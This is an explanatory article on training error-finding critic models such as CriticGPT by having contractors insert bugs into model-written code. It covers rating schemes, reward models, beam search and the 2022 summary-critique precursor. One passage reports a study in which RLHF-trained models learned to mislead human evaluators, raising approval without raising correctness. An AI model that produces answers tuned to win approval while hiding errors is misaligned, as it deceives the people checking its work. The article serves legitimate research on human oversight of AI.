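# Training error-finding critic models on deliberately inserted bugs and flaws

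## What critic models do and why errors are inserted to train them

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. Developers build critics mainly to help people check the work of other language models, because checking a computer program or a summary of a long text is slow and unreliable. One way to train a critic is to take answers written by a model, have people or programs insert errors into them, and reward the critic for pointing those errors out. The best-documented critic of this kind is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4 and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024).

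In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that a code-review model checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. These reactions are a weak measure of how well the model finds bugs, because developers cannot react to a bug that it missed.

### What a critic reads and writes

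McAleese and colleagues illustrate CriticGPT with a small programming task. The user wants a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function converts the path to its full form and opens the file if `startswith()` shows that the path begins with `/safedir`.

The test is wrong, though it looks right, because `startswith()` only compares characters. It accepts `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which begins with `/safedir`. It also accepts a symbolic link (a file system entry that points to another location) inside `/safedir` that leads outside it. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and wrote that the check is insecure, that users could exploit it with symbolic links or similarly named directories, and that `os.path.commonpath()` or a more robust method would be better. The vulnerability is real, but `commonpath()`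 fixes only the problem with directory names, since it does not follow links.

The critic's full output is called a *critique*. It usually has several comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. The other comments on this answer are weaker. In one, CriticGPT objects that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing. In another, it warns that printing an unexpected error message could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these issues. A *nitpick* is a complaint that is true but trivial, and a *hallucinated bug* is a reported problem that the answer does not have.

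Two measures distinguish false alarms from missed errors. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real. If a critique lists four problems and only one exists, its precision is 25%. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the critique reports. If the code has two bugs and the critique names one, its recall is 50%. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in the critique, so a critic can gain recall simply by reporting more problems. A high catch rate is therefore weak evidence of a good critic unless the number of false alarms is also known.

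### Learning from ratings, and from raters' mistakes

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method it also used for ChatGPT. People rate several outputs for the same prompt against each other. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgements. In the common Bradley–Terry form, it gives each output a score *r* and estimates the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so equal scores give a probability of one half. An optimisation algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model, or *policy*, until its outputs score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence as the standard one, alongside newer methods that learn directly from the preferences.

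In this process, the only information about whether an answer is correct comes from the raters. If they overlook a bug, they give the buggy answer a good rating, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the policy learns to produce more of them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, which made them harder for the people comparing its responses to spot.

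Experiments on models from 2024 provide evidence of the damage. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions before and after this kind of training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward. The training raised human approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. Imperfections in the reward appear to be the cause, because models optimised against a different reward misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

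Researchers are interested in critics because a rater who has a good list of an answer's faults is less likely to reward those faults. But the critic also has to be trained, and if it learns from human ratings too, the same problem recurs because raters can reward faults in its critiques.

### The labelling problem

A rater who compares two critiques of an answer needs to know what is wrong with the answer to tell a correct critique from a merely plausible one. McAleese and colleagues give CriticGPT's critique of a short program for encrypting text. CriticGPT commented that the program imports a library under a name that could clash with an outdated and insecure library, and that the program discards the tag that would show whether anyone had altered the message. Both comments sound like those of a careful security reviewer. McAleese and colleagues report that the critique contains at least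 one hallucinated bug, but they do not identify it. A rater without some knowledge of Python's encryption libraries would have to guess which comments were correct.

Inserting errors avoids this problem. An *inserted error* is one that a person, a rule or a model puts into an answer on purpose, as when a programmer replaces a sound directory check with `startswith()`. A *natural error* is one that a model or person makes while trying to do the task correctly, as when ChatGPT wrote the `startswith()` line itself. The code may be identical in the two cases, but somebody knows about the inserted error from the start and can write down what it is. Raters can then use it as a *reference bug*, a known error with a written description, to check critiques. For CriticGPT, contractors edited bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review.

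McAleese and colleagues also considered training on unmodified answers, which would be simpler, but gave four objections. First, preferences between critiques depend partly on style, so a fluent critique can win a comparison for reasons unrelated to what it found, and the win rate may overstate how good the critic is. Second, contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique. Third, they may struggle to notice that a critique missed an important bug, since they would have to find the bug themselves. Fourth, many answers contain no severe error, and comparing critiques of those answers does little to teach a critic to find severe errors.

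Inserting errors addresses these objections to different degrees. It almost entirely resolves the last one, because every altered answer contains an error to find. A rater who has the description of the inserted bug can also see immediately whether a critique missed it, though any other bugs in the original code remain as hidden as before. Style still has some influence, but less, because the rater can check the critique against a known bug. The objection about obscure claims is the least resolved. A rater who knows that the directory check is broken can tell whether one comment is right, but must still work out whether the other three are true.

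The pattern of agreement among raters fits this reading. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code with no reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better overall. Agreement improved significantly when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. A reward model can hardly learn a consistent standard from raters who do not share one, though raters who agree can still be wrong. Critics trained only on unmodified answers also did far worse in automated tests.

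Bugs collected from old software projects would also provide known errors, but McAleese and colleagues preferred to alter ChatGPT's own answers because the code around the bug then stays close to what a language model writes. The speaker in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that one can insert a flaw into a response without knowing how good the response was. The flaw is still a known difference between the two versions.

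### The 2022 precursor

Two years earlier, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, had already tested critics on flaws that were deliberately planted and recorded. The task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For training, people wrote critiques of model-written summaries, whose flaws were natural rather than planted. The training set for this task had about 15,000 of these critiques, and the model learned to imitate them through supervised learning.

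The main experiment used longer passages than the critic had trained on, with three summaries for each question. The researchers' best model wrote one, and a labeller (a paid rater) wrote the other two, one honest and one intended to mislead. Six other labellers then looked for faults, two per summary, one with help and one without. The help was a list of up to eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, ranked by how helpful the model predicted a person would find them. Labellers could use a critique unchanged, edit it or ignore it, and they had no time limit.

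Labellers with help found about 50% more faults. Those without help criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with help criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The increase was largest for minor faults and omissions, and smaller for major faults and inaccuracies.

These figures do not show that the extra faults were real. People who see eight critiques may start to accept bad ones, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. They used misleading summaries to get around this problem. They told writers to produce answers that were clearly wrong but took a reader a long time to recognise as wrong, and to write down the intended flaw. In one honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take a girl's father in the winter of 1990,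 while in the misleading version they came for her mother. The writer noted the swap, so it is clear what a labeller should find.

Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it, each with a standard error of about five points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged the other labellers' critiques and accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without it. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and their quality did not noticeably drop.

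| What Saunders and colleagues measured on misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers with help still missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. Two published samples suggest that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because a missing sentence leaves no wrong text to quote. In a summary about Azerbaijan's government, the writer had changed "police service" to "judges" in a sentence about the interior ministry. The labeller without help overlooked this, but the labeller with help adopted a model-written critique that caught it. In a summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, the writer had deleted a closing sentence saying that one division has almost 50 responsibilities, and neither labeller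 noticed.

The study was a demonstration on an easy task. Labellers needed up to about ten minutes for a summary, so help could make only a limited difference. The critic had also learned only to imitate human critiques, so it was unlikely to write one that no labeller would have written. When labellers ranked critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more than when they ranked the summaries themselves. By this measure, critiques were no easier to judge than the summaries, though the hope behind critics is that they would be.

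CriticGPT kept the basic design from Saunders and colleagues but replaced imitation with RLHF. The 2022 critic was trained on natural flaws and tested on planted ones, so the result shows that a critic trained this way can help people find errors planted by someone else. The large majority of CriticGPT's training data came from answers with inserted bugs, but the errors that matter in use are those that models make unaided, so what it learns from inserted errors must *transfer* to natural ones. A critic that caught 80 of 100 inserted bugs but only 30 of 100 equally difficult natural bugs would transfer poorly.

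The condition about difficulty is hard to meet. McAleese and colleagues describe their inserted bugs as more severe on average than the natural ones in their comparison set, and harder for people to catch, partly because a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. They also acknowledge that inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from the natural errors of language models. A person who hides a bug in working code produces different errors from a model that misunderstands a request, and a critic may learn the patterns in the person's bugs. The evidence therefore has to show whether skill at finding inserted errors carries over to natural ones.

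## How annotators insert a bug into model-written code

Transfer depends partly on what the inserted bugs are like, which depends on how people make them. For CriticGPT, OpenAI used contractors from the pool that also worked on ChatGPT's training, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. In a procedure McAleese and colleagues call *tampering*, a contractor edits a bug into an answer that ChatGPT wrote, describes the bug, and checks that a critic does not find it too easily.

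### Choosing an answer and editing it

Almost all the answers came from data OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. A filter kept a response if at least half of its lines were Python. The researchers then took the largest block of code as the answer and discarded everything else, including ChatGPT's explanation of the code.

This left short, self-contained programs. The answers that contractors altered averaged 396 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few dozen lines of code. Each was a single file, so no bug could depend on how files work together. Trębacz later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. OpenAI's 2025 code reviewer can search all of a project's code and run it.

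A constructed example shows what the contractor does. Suppose a user asked for a Python function that merges any intervals that overlap or touch, and ChatGPT gave this correct answer:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
        else:
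            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by where they start and goes through them in order. If an interval starts before the previous one ends, or exactly where it ends, the function joins the two. Otherwise it begins a new interval. The contractor deletes one character from the fourth line, so that "less than or equal" becomes "less than":

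```python
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
```

The edited function still runs, and it gives the right result for most inputs. It fails when one interval starts exactly where another ends.

| Input | Original function | Edited function |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (3, 5), which overlap | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| (1, 2) and (4, 5), with a gap between them | (1, 2) and (4, 5) | (1, 2) and (4, 5) |
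| (1, 3) and (3, 5), which touch | (1, 5) | (1, 3) and (3, 5) |

A reviewer who tried one overlapping pair and one separate pair would notice nothing wrong.

The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. For example, they might write, "Intervals that share only an endpoint stay separate, because the comparison uses `<` where it needs `<=`. For `[(1, 3), (3, 5)]` the function returns both intervals, but the task asks for `[(1, 5)]`." A note such as "I changed `<=` to `<`" would be less useful, because the critic sees only the edited code and could never write it. Since a critic could write the description, contractors can compare it with the critics' own output.

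The description also has to mention the task. If the user had asked to merge only overlapping intervals, `<` would be defensible and the edit would not be a bug.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the step with an even shorter program, a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. The original, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new list each time, while the edited version, `[[]] * n`, repeats one list *n* times. The results look identical when printed until a program adds an item to one of the lists. In the edited version, that item then appears in all of them. The published description of the bug covers both the cause (several references to the same list) and the consequence.

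### The check against a critic

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to verify, before submitting each bug, that a language-model critic missed it in at least one of three sampled critiques. A language model's output is partly random, so three critiques of the same code can differ. For the interval function, the critic might identify the faulty comparison in one critique but mention only the lack of input validation in another and unclear variable names in the third. The bug would pass because two of the three critiques missed it.

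If all three critiques had caught the bug, the contractor would need a trickier one. They might restore the `<=` and remove the call to `max` instead, so that the merged interval always ends where the latest interval ends. That version fails only when an interval lies inside an earlier one. For example, given (1, 10) and (2, 3), it returns (1, 3). The contractor can find out whether a critic finds this bug harder to spot only by running the check again.

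The rule is lenient. If the critic catches a given bug in one sample with probability *p*, it catches the bug in all three with probability *p*³, so the bug passes with probability 1 − *p*³. The last column below gives the probability of passing under a stricter, hypothetical rule that requires the critic to miss the bug all three times, which is (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance of catching the bug in one sample | Passes if one miss is enough | Passes if three misses are needed |
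|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |

The rule used for CriticGPT removes only bugs that the critic almost always catches. A bug that it catches four times out of five still has a roughly even chance of being kept. There is good reason not to make the rule much stricter, because if the critic never finds a bug, contractors have no successful critiques to prefer over the failures.

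A lenient rule can still change the collection as a whole. If a collection had equal numbers of bugs with catch probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the critic would catch about 80% of them on average. Among the bugs that pass the check, the average would fall to about 60%, because the check removes nearly all the easiest ones.

McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, so in practice the filter was weaker than this. Repeated attempts would weaken it further. If a contractor reran the check on an unchanged bug with a catch probability of 0.9, the bug would pass within three attempts about 61% of the time.

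McAleese and colleagues nevertheless report that collecting bugs in this way made them noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to detect. They give no figure for the increase. Filtering may explain only part of it, since contractors who watch a critic find their bugs can also learn which kinds it finds easily and stop inserting them.

The researchers updated the critic available to contractors twice during data collection. Contractors tested much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT. A bug is therefore subtle only relative to the critic that missed it, and a later CriticGPT might easily catch one that ChatGPT missed.

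The inserted bugs in the test set came from the same procedure, which complicates the comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT. If contractors kept some bugs because ChatGPT had missed them, ChatGPT's catch rate on those bugs will be lower than on bugs chosen without using ChatGPT. Part of CriticGPT's advantage on inserted bugs may come from that selection. Bugs that contractors tested against an early CriticGPT would reduce that advantage, and the published results do not separate the two groups.

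### Looking for traces of the edit

Training on thousands of tampered examples could also teach a critic to spot human edits instead of bugs. A person who edits ChatGPT's code may leave traces unrelated to the bug, such as unusual spacing or a variable name that ChatGPT would not choose. A critic that relied on these traces would do well on inserted bugs but badly on natural ones, which lack them.

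Comments inside the code can leave traces of the edit that are harder to avoid. If ChatGPT had written the comment "join intervals that overlap or touch" above the comparison in the interval function, the edited line would contradict it. A model that had misread the request from the start would more likely have made the same mistake in both the comment and the code. Discarding ChatGPT's explanation removes one possible source of contradiction but leaves these comments in place.

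To find out whether inserted bugs were trivially detectable, McAleese and colleagues trained language models as classifiers, which they call discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. The discriminators learned from pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a given piece was good. Training minimised the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most. To make the discriminators as strong as possible, the researchers added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and adjusted the mixture to give the best results on the tampering task.

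Small models did poorly on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size, which the researchers plot from one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to the full amount. They give no accuracy figures in the text.

The small models' failure is good evidence that the inserted bugs don't leave crude traces such as odd spacing, which a small model could learn to recognise. The large models' better results are harder to interpret, because a large classifier may understand the code well enough to detect the bug, or it may detect a stylistic trace that the small models could not.

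McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them, even though the classifier had evidently found no usable trace in this code. The critics might have used some trace that the classifier overlooked, but a trace alone would only help a critic flag a suspicious line, not explain that touching intervals stay separate. The result suggests that the critics were often responding to the bugs themselves.

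Another reason the researchers trained classifiers was to learn how much a model can recognise as wrong without being able to explain it. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), models were better at recognising that their own summaries were flawed than at describing the flaws, and the gap did not appear to shrink as models grew.

CriticGPT's results did not fit that pattern well. The classifiers' scores poorly predicted how well the critics did, and in many cases the critic succeeded where the classifier failed. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to draw out what a model knows. This may be because a classifier has to reduce the whole program to a single number, while a critic can quote one line and work out its consequences in writing.

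### Inserted bugs and the bugs that raters had caught

McAleese and colleagues use the term *human detected bugs* for the natural bugs that they found easier and less severe. These bugs came from programming answers that an earlier rater had given a low score, with a clear explanation of what was wrong.

They measured difficulty by how often a human-written critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem. They measured severity on a scale from 1 to 7. Both results appear as bar charts without printed values.

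The inserted bugs were hard to find even though reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes for each critique and could run the code and consult reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons, in order of importance, why people caught fewer inserted bugs than the critics did: people wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to see. Part of the difficulty therefore lay with the reviewers, but short reviews alone cannot explain the difference between the two sets of bugs, because contractors from the same pool reviewed both.

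A more serious limitation is that the natural set leaves out bugs that raters overlooked, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for catching. Without them, the comparison cannot show that inserted bugs were harder than natural bugs in general.

The severity result has a similar gap, because the ratings cover only bugs that a critique caught. They provide little information about the severity of the bugs that reviewers missed, and the inserted set had more of those.

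Severity and difficulty can also vary independently. In a calendar program, the `<` bug would cause a minor fault, displaying two back-to-back meetings as separate blocks. Omitting `max` could make the program show someone as free for most of a day that they had already booked. Each bug takes a single short edit and affects only some inputs.

Inserted bugs are probably also more localized than natural ones. A contractor who changes one fragment of working code and explains the change in a short comment will rarely produce a fault that runs through the whole program. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, but its work on CriticGPT focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the speaker, who worked on CriticGPT, warns that the distribution of inserted flaws "matters a lot" and is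 hard to make natural.

### The size of the dataset

McAleese and colleagues do not state how many answers contractors altered, but they report the total and average number of tokens in the training data. Dividing the total by the average gives an estimate.

| Training data for CriticGPT | With inserted bugs | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens in the questions | 798,900 | 528,000 |
| Average tokens per question | 110 | 92 |
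| Average tokens per answer | 396 | 313 |
| Estimated number of examples | about 7,300 | about 5,700 |
| Estimated model-written critiques per example | 3 | 4 |

The last row supports the estimate. Contractors compared four critiques at a time. For altered code, one of the four was their own description of the bug, and models wrote the other three. The token counts for the critiques give the same numbers.

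By this estimate, about 56% of the examples had inserted bugs, and counting tokens in the answers instead raises the share only to about 62%. McAleese and colleagues state that the "large majority" of the training data came from tampering, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. They do not explain the difference, so "more than half" is the safer description.

The altered answers were also about a quarter longer than the unmodified ones. Tampering probably does not explain the difference, since a bug such as the one in the interval function adds no text. The questions, which contractors did not edit, were longer too, so the two groups must have contained somewhat different tasks. Longer programs offer more places to hide a bug, and this may have influenced which answers contractors altered. A critic trained on this data could learn to expect serious bugs in longer answers.

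McAleese and colleagues collected the data over several months, while training many critics of different sizes, and merged it all into one training set. They did not release the set because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. Researchers outside OpenAI therefore cannot sort the inserted bugs by type or compare them directly with the errors language models make on their own.

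## How an inserted bug becomes a training signal

Once the bug is in place, the contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug, which McAleese and colleagues call the *gold critique*. These comparisons then train the reward model.

### Rating four critiques

Contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several attributes. For *critique-bug inclusion* (CBI), 1 means the critique definitely missed the reference bug, 4 means the contractor is unsure, and 7 means the critique definitely included it. If the contractor inserted several bugs, each gets its own CBI rating. For *comprehensiveness*, 1 means the critique missed clear and severe problems, and 7 means it mentioned all of them. Contractors also rate whether the critique contains at least one nitpick, whether it contains at least one hallucinated bug, and how concise it is. Finally, they give an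 overall rating, from 1 for the worst critique of the four to 7 for the best, and write an explanation.

In the interval function, the altered comparison leaves touching intervals separate although the user wanted them merged. Suppose the contractor sees these four critiques:

- "Intervals that share only an endpoint stay separate, because the comparison uses `<` where it needs `<=`."
- "The comparison should use `<=`, or touching intervals stay separate. The call to `sorted` also reorders the caller's own list."
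- "The function has no docstring, and `merged` is a vague name."
- "The function handles overlapping and separate intervals. I found no problems."

The claim about `sorted` is false, because `sorted` returns a new list and leaves the original alone. A careful contractor might give these ratings:

| Critique | CBI | Comprehensive | Has a nitpick | Has a hallucinated bug | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
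| Names the bug | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Names the bug and adds a false claim | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Lists nitpicks | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports no problems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single attribute would work as a training target. CBI does not distinguish between the two critiques that name the bug, and a critic rewarded for CBI alone could list twenty guesses, only one of which needs to be right. A critic rewarded only for avoiding hallucinated bugs could report nothing. The overall rating has to balance these faults, and McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks. The order of the last two critiques is still a matter of taste, since some contractors would prefer two harmless remarks to an empty review.

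People apply a rating scale more consistently within one set of four critiques than from one task to another, so the researchers looked at which critique of the same code scored higher rather than at absolute scores. They did not tell contractors who had written each critique, but contractors would presumably recognise their own. Contractors typically rated their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

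This inflation may have affected what the critic learned. Gold critiques averaged 126 tokens, while the models' critiques of altered code averaged 310. If contractors favoured their own work, they also favoured short critiques about one bug.

### The reward model and PPO

The reward model learns to predict only the overall ranking, so CBI affects the reward indirectly. A contractor who has just decided whether each critique names the bug is likely to consider that when giving the overall rating.

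*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, explains how a ranking becomes training data. A ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four critiques give six. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected),

where *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model scores the preferred critique one point above the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores it one point below, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The InstructGPT researchers kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into a single dataset.

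In the interval example, four of the six pairs compare a critique that names the bug with one that does not, and a contractor can rank all four using the description of the inserted bug. Of the other two pairs, one depends on knowing what `sorted` does and the other on taste. A contractor who had no description and believed that `<` was correct would probably reverse all four of the first rankings, because both critiques that name the bug would seem to report a hallucinated one.

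The researchers trained CriticGPT's reward model on all their critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as their computing budget allowed. They started every reward model and policy, for both CriticGPT and ChatGPT, from the same checkpoint (a saved model state). They then optimised the critic with PPO, which makes choices more likely if they led to better-than-expected scores and less likely otherwise. PPO keeps each update small by removing any incentive to move a choice's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times that value (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

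For this stage, CriticGPT received only requests for critiques, all from the reward model's dataset. Its fine-tuning used less computing power than ChatGPT's.

### Agreement between raters

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on each attribute with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Raters agreed more on CBI than on comprehensiveness, hallucinated bugs or nitpicks, probably because CBI only requires them to match a comment to a description of the bug, while the other ratings require some independent knowledge of the code.

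To measure agreement on overall preference, the researchers counted how often two contractors who had judged the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, breaking ties at random.

Contractors agreed more about altered code than about low-rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug, but the bug's description is probably not the only reason. The programs were different, and nobody had selected the low-rated answers for having a bug that a person could describe well. Inserted bugs may have made it easier to tell which critique was better. A cleaner test would have contractors compare the same critiques of the same altered code with and without the description.

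### Why noisy comparisons weaken the reward

Disagreement makes the reward model less sensitive to the qualities that matter. Suppose that 95% of the time, well-informed raters prefer a critique that names the bug to one that misses it. The reward model should learn a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, between the two scores. If a share *ε* of the labels is reversed at random, the observed preference falls to *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*) × 0.95, and the gap shrinks with it.

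| Share of labels reversed | Observed preference for naming the bug | Gap in reward | Effect on the ideal policy's odds of naming the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.9 | 19 times higher |
| 20% | 77% | 1.2 | 3.3 times higher |
| 40% | 59% | 0.4 | 1.4 times higher |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no change |

The last column assumes a weight of 1 on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best possible policy then multiplies the odds of one critique over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards.

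Raters who cannot tell whether a bug is real can still see that one critique is longer or sounds more confident. Their uncertainty adds noise to their preferences about correctness but not to those about style, so style accounts for more of the reward. Developers cannot correct this by weakening the penalty, which would work only if noise shrank every gap equally.

Experiments on chatbot replies give indirect support. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of the pairs. The average gap in reward halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped for one model and about 33% for the other. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, since for the more sensitive model it stayed above 61% with 30% of the pairs swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. A model trained on pure noise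 ordered the replies by length rather than scoring them randomly.

The unswapped data was probably noisy too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy, though mistakes are hard to distinguish from differences in taste. It also describes the noise as concentrated in complex or ambiguous cases, where people disagree more. For critiques, such cases would include the obscure technical claims that raters most need to judge correctly.

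*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li showing that learning can still be effective despite moderate noise if the data is well structured.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that noise explains why critics trained only on unmodified answers did so badly in automated tests, which used GPT-4 in place of human raters. That is plausible, but leaving out the altered answers also reduced the number of severe bugs in the training data and may have cut its size by more than half.

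Some newer methods don't use raters. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a verifier, a model that predicts whether a coding agent's work is correct. In the reinforcement learning stage, the verifier receives +1 when its yes-or-no verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise. Disagreement between raters can't affect this reward, but the reward also doesn't depend on the verifier's explanation. A verifier that rejects the interval function because of the call to `sorted` would receive the same +1 as one that found the faulty comparison.

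*Critique-RL* (2025) covers a reward based on how a second model revises its answer using the critique. In a preliminary experiment with a small model on school mathematics problems, this reward alone made the critic too conservative, and it encouraged the second model to leave its answers unchanged. Both rewards also depend on knowing whether an answer is right. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no automatic check, so they kept human raters and gave them a known bug.

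### Force Sampling Beam Search

The reward model is also useful after training. *Force Sampling Beam Search* (FSBS) generates many critiques of the same code, makes the critic keep looking for problems, and uses the reward model to choose among the critiques, all without changing the critic itself.

CriticGPT writes each comment below a quoted passage of code, or *highlight*, which begins with three backticks. FSBS uses this format to force new comments:

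1. The program starts a critique with three backticks, so the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of the two, along with any last paragraph that quotes no code, such as a general closing remark. It adds three more backticks, and the critic continues each critique in four ways, giving eight new versions.
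4. The program again keeps the best two and repeats the third step until it has completed four rounds.
5. The program chooses the final critique from all the versions generated in all the rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight. With four samples, two survivors and four rounds, the total is 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28.

The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

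reward + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.2 and two highlights, while another has a reward of 0.7 and five highlights.

| Length modifier | Reward 1.2, two highlights | Reward 0.7, five highlights | Chosen critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | The shorter one |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | The longer one |

The choice changes at a modifier of 1/6, where the longer critique's three extra highlights exactly make up for its reward being 0.5 lower.

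Once the critic has named the faulty comparison in the interval function, requiring another comment forces it to quote and criticize another passage, even if the rest of the code is sound. It might then make the false claim about `sorted`. The reward model should score that version lower, but a high length modifier can outweigh the difference.

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length in the search. CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights at these settings. ChatGPT's critiques were longer, averaging four to seven highlights. This difference is consistent with the reward model having learned to prefer short critiques, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

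The modifier affects only the last step, so a developer can favour longer or shorter critiques without retraining. The right setting depends on the use. OpenAI considers precision more important than recall for the usability of the code reviewer trained as part of its later Codex models. Someone checking training data might accept more false alarms to miss fewer bugs.

### Results on inserted bugs

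McAleese and colleagues tested critics on inserted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. They also paid contractors to review the altered code without help. Other contractors then rated all the critiques. These raters saw a description of the bug but didn't know who had written each critique.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT, and both caught many more than the contractors. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The researchers also express such preferences as Elo scores, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 76% of comparisons and a 300-point lead to winning 85%.

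McAleese and colleagues say the contractors had a lower catch rate mainly because they wrote so few comments in their roughly 50 minutes per task. The contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4%. The researchers think some people could surely outperform these models. The sample represents the experienced contractors who produced OpenAI's training data, not the best available code reviewers.

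How contractors selected bugs does not seem to explain why the models outperformed people, and if anything it worked against the models. Contractors were supposed to discard bugs that a model always caught, but they had no similar check for bugs that another person would easily find.

Review length is a more serious complication, because a longer list of comments is more likely to include the reference bug. Contractors working alone also made far fewer false or trivial claims than either model, although CriticGPT made substantially fewer than ChatGPT. The models found more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but readers had to sort through more bad comments to benefit.

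In another experiment, contractors could edit a draft critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or removed its comments but less often added their own. On altered code, their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. With a good draft, people could evidently recognise many problems they would not have found themselves and reject some of the false ones.

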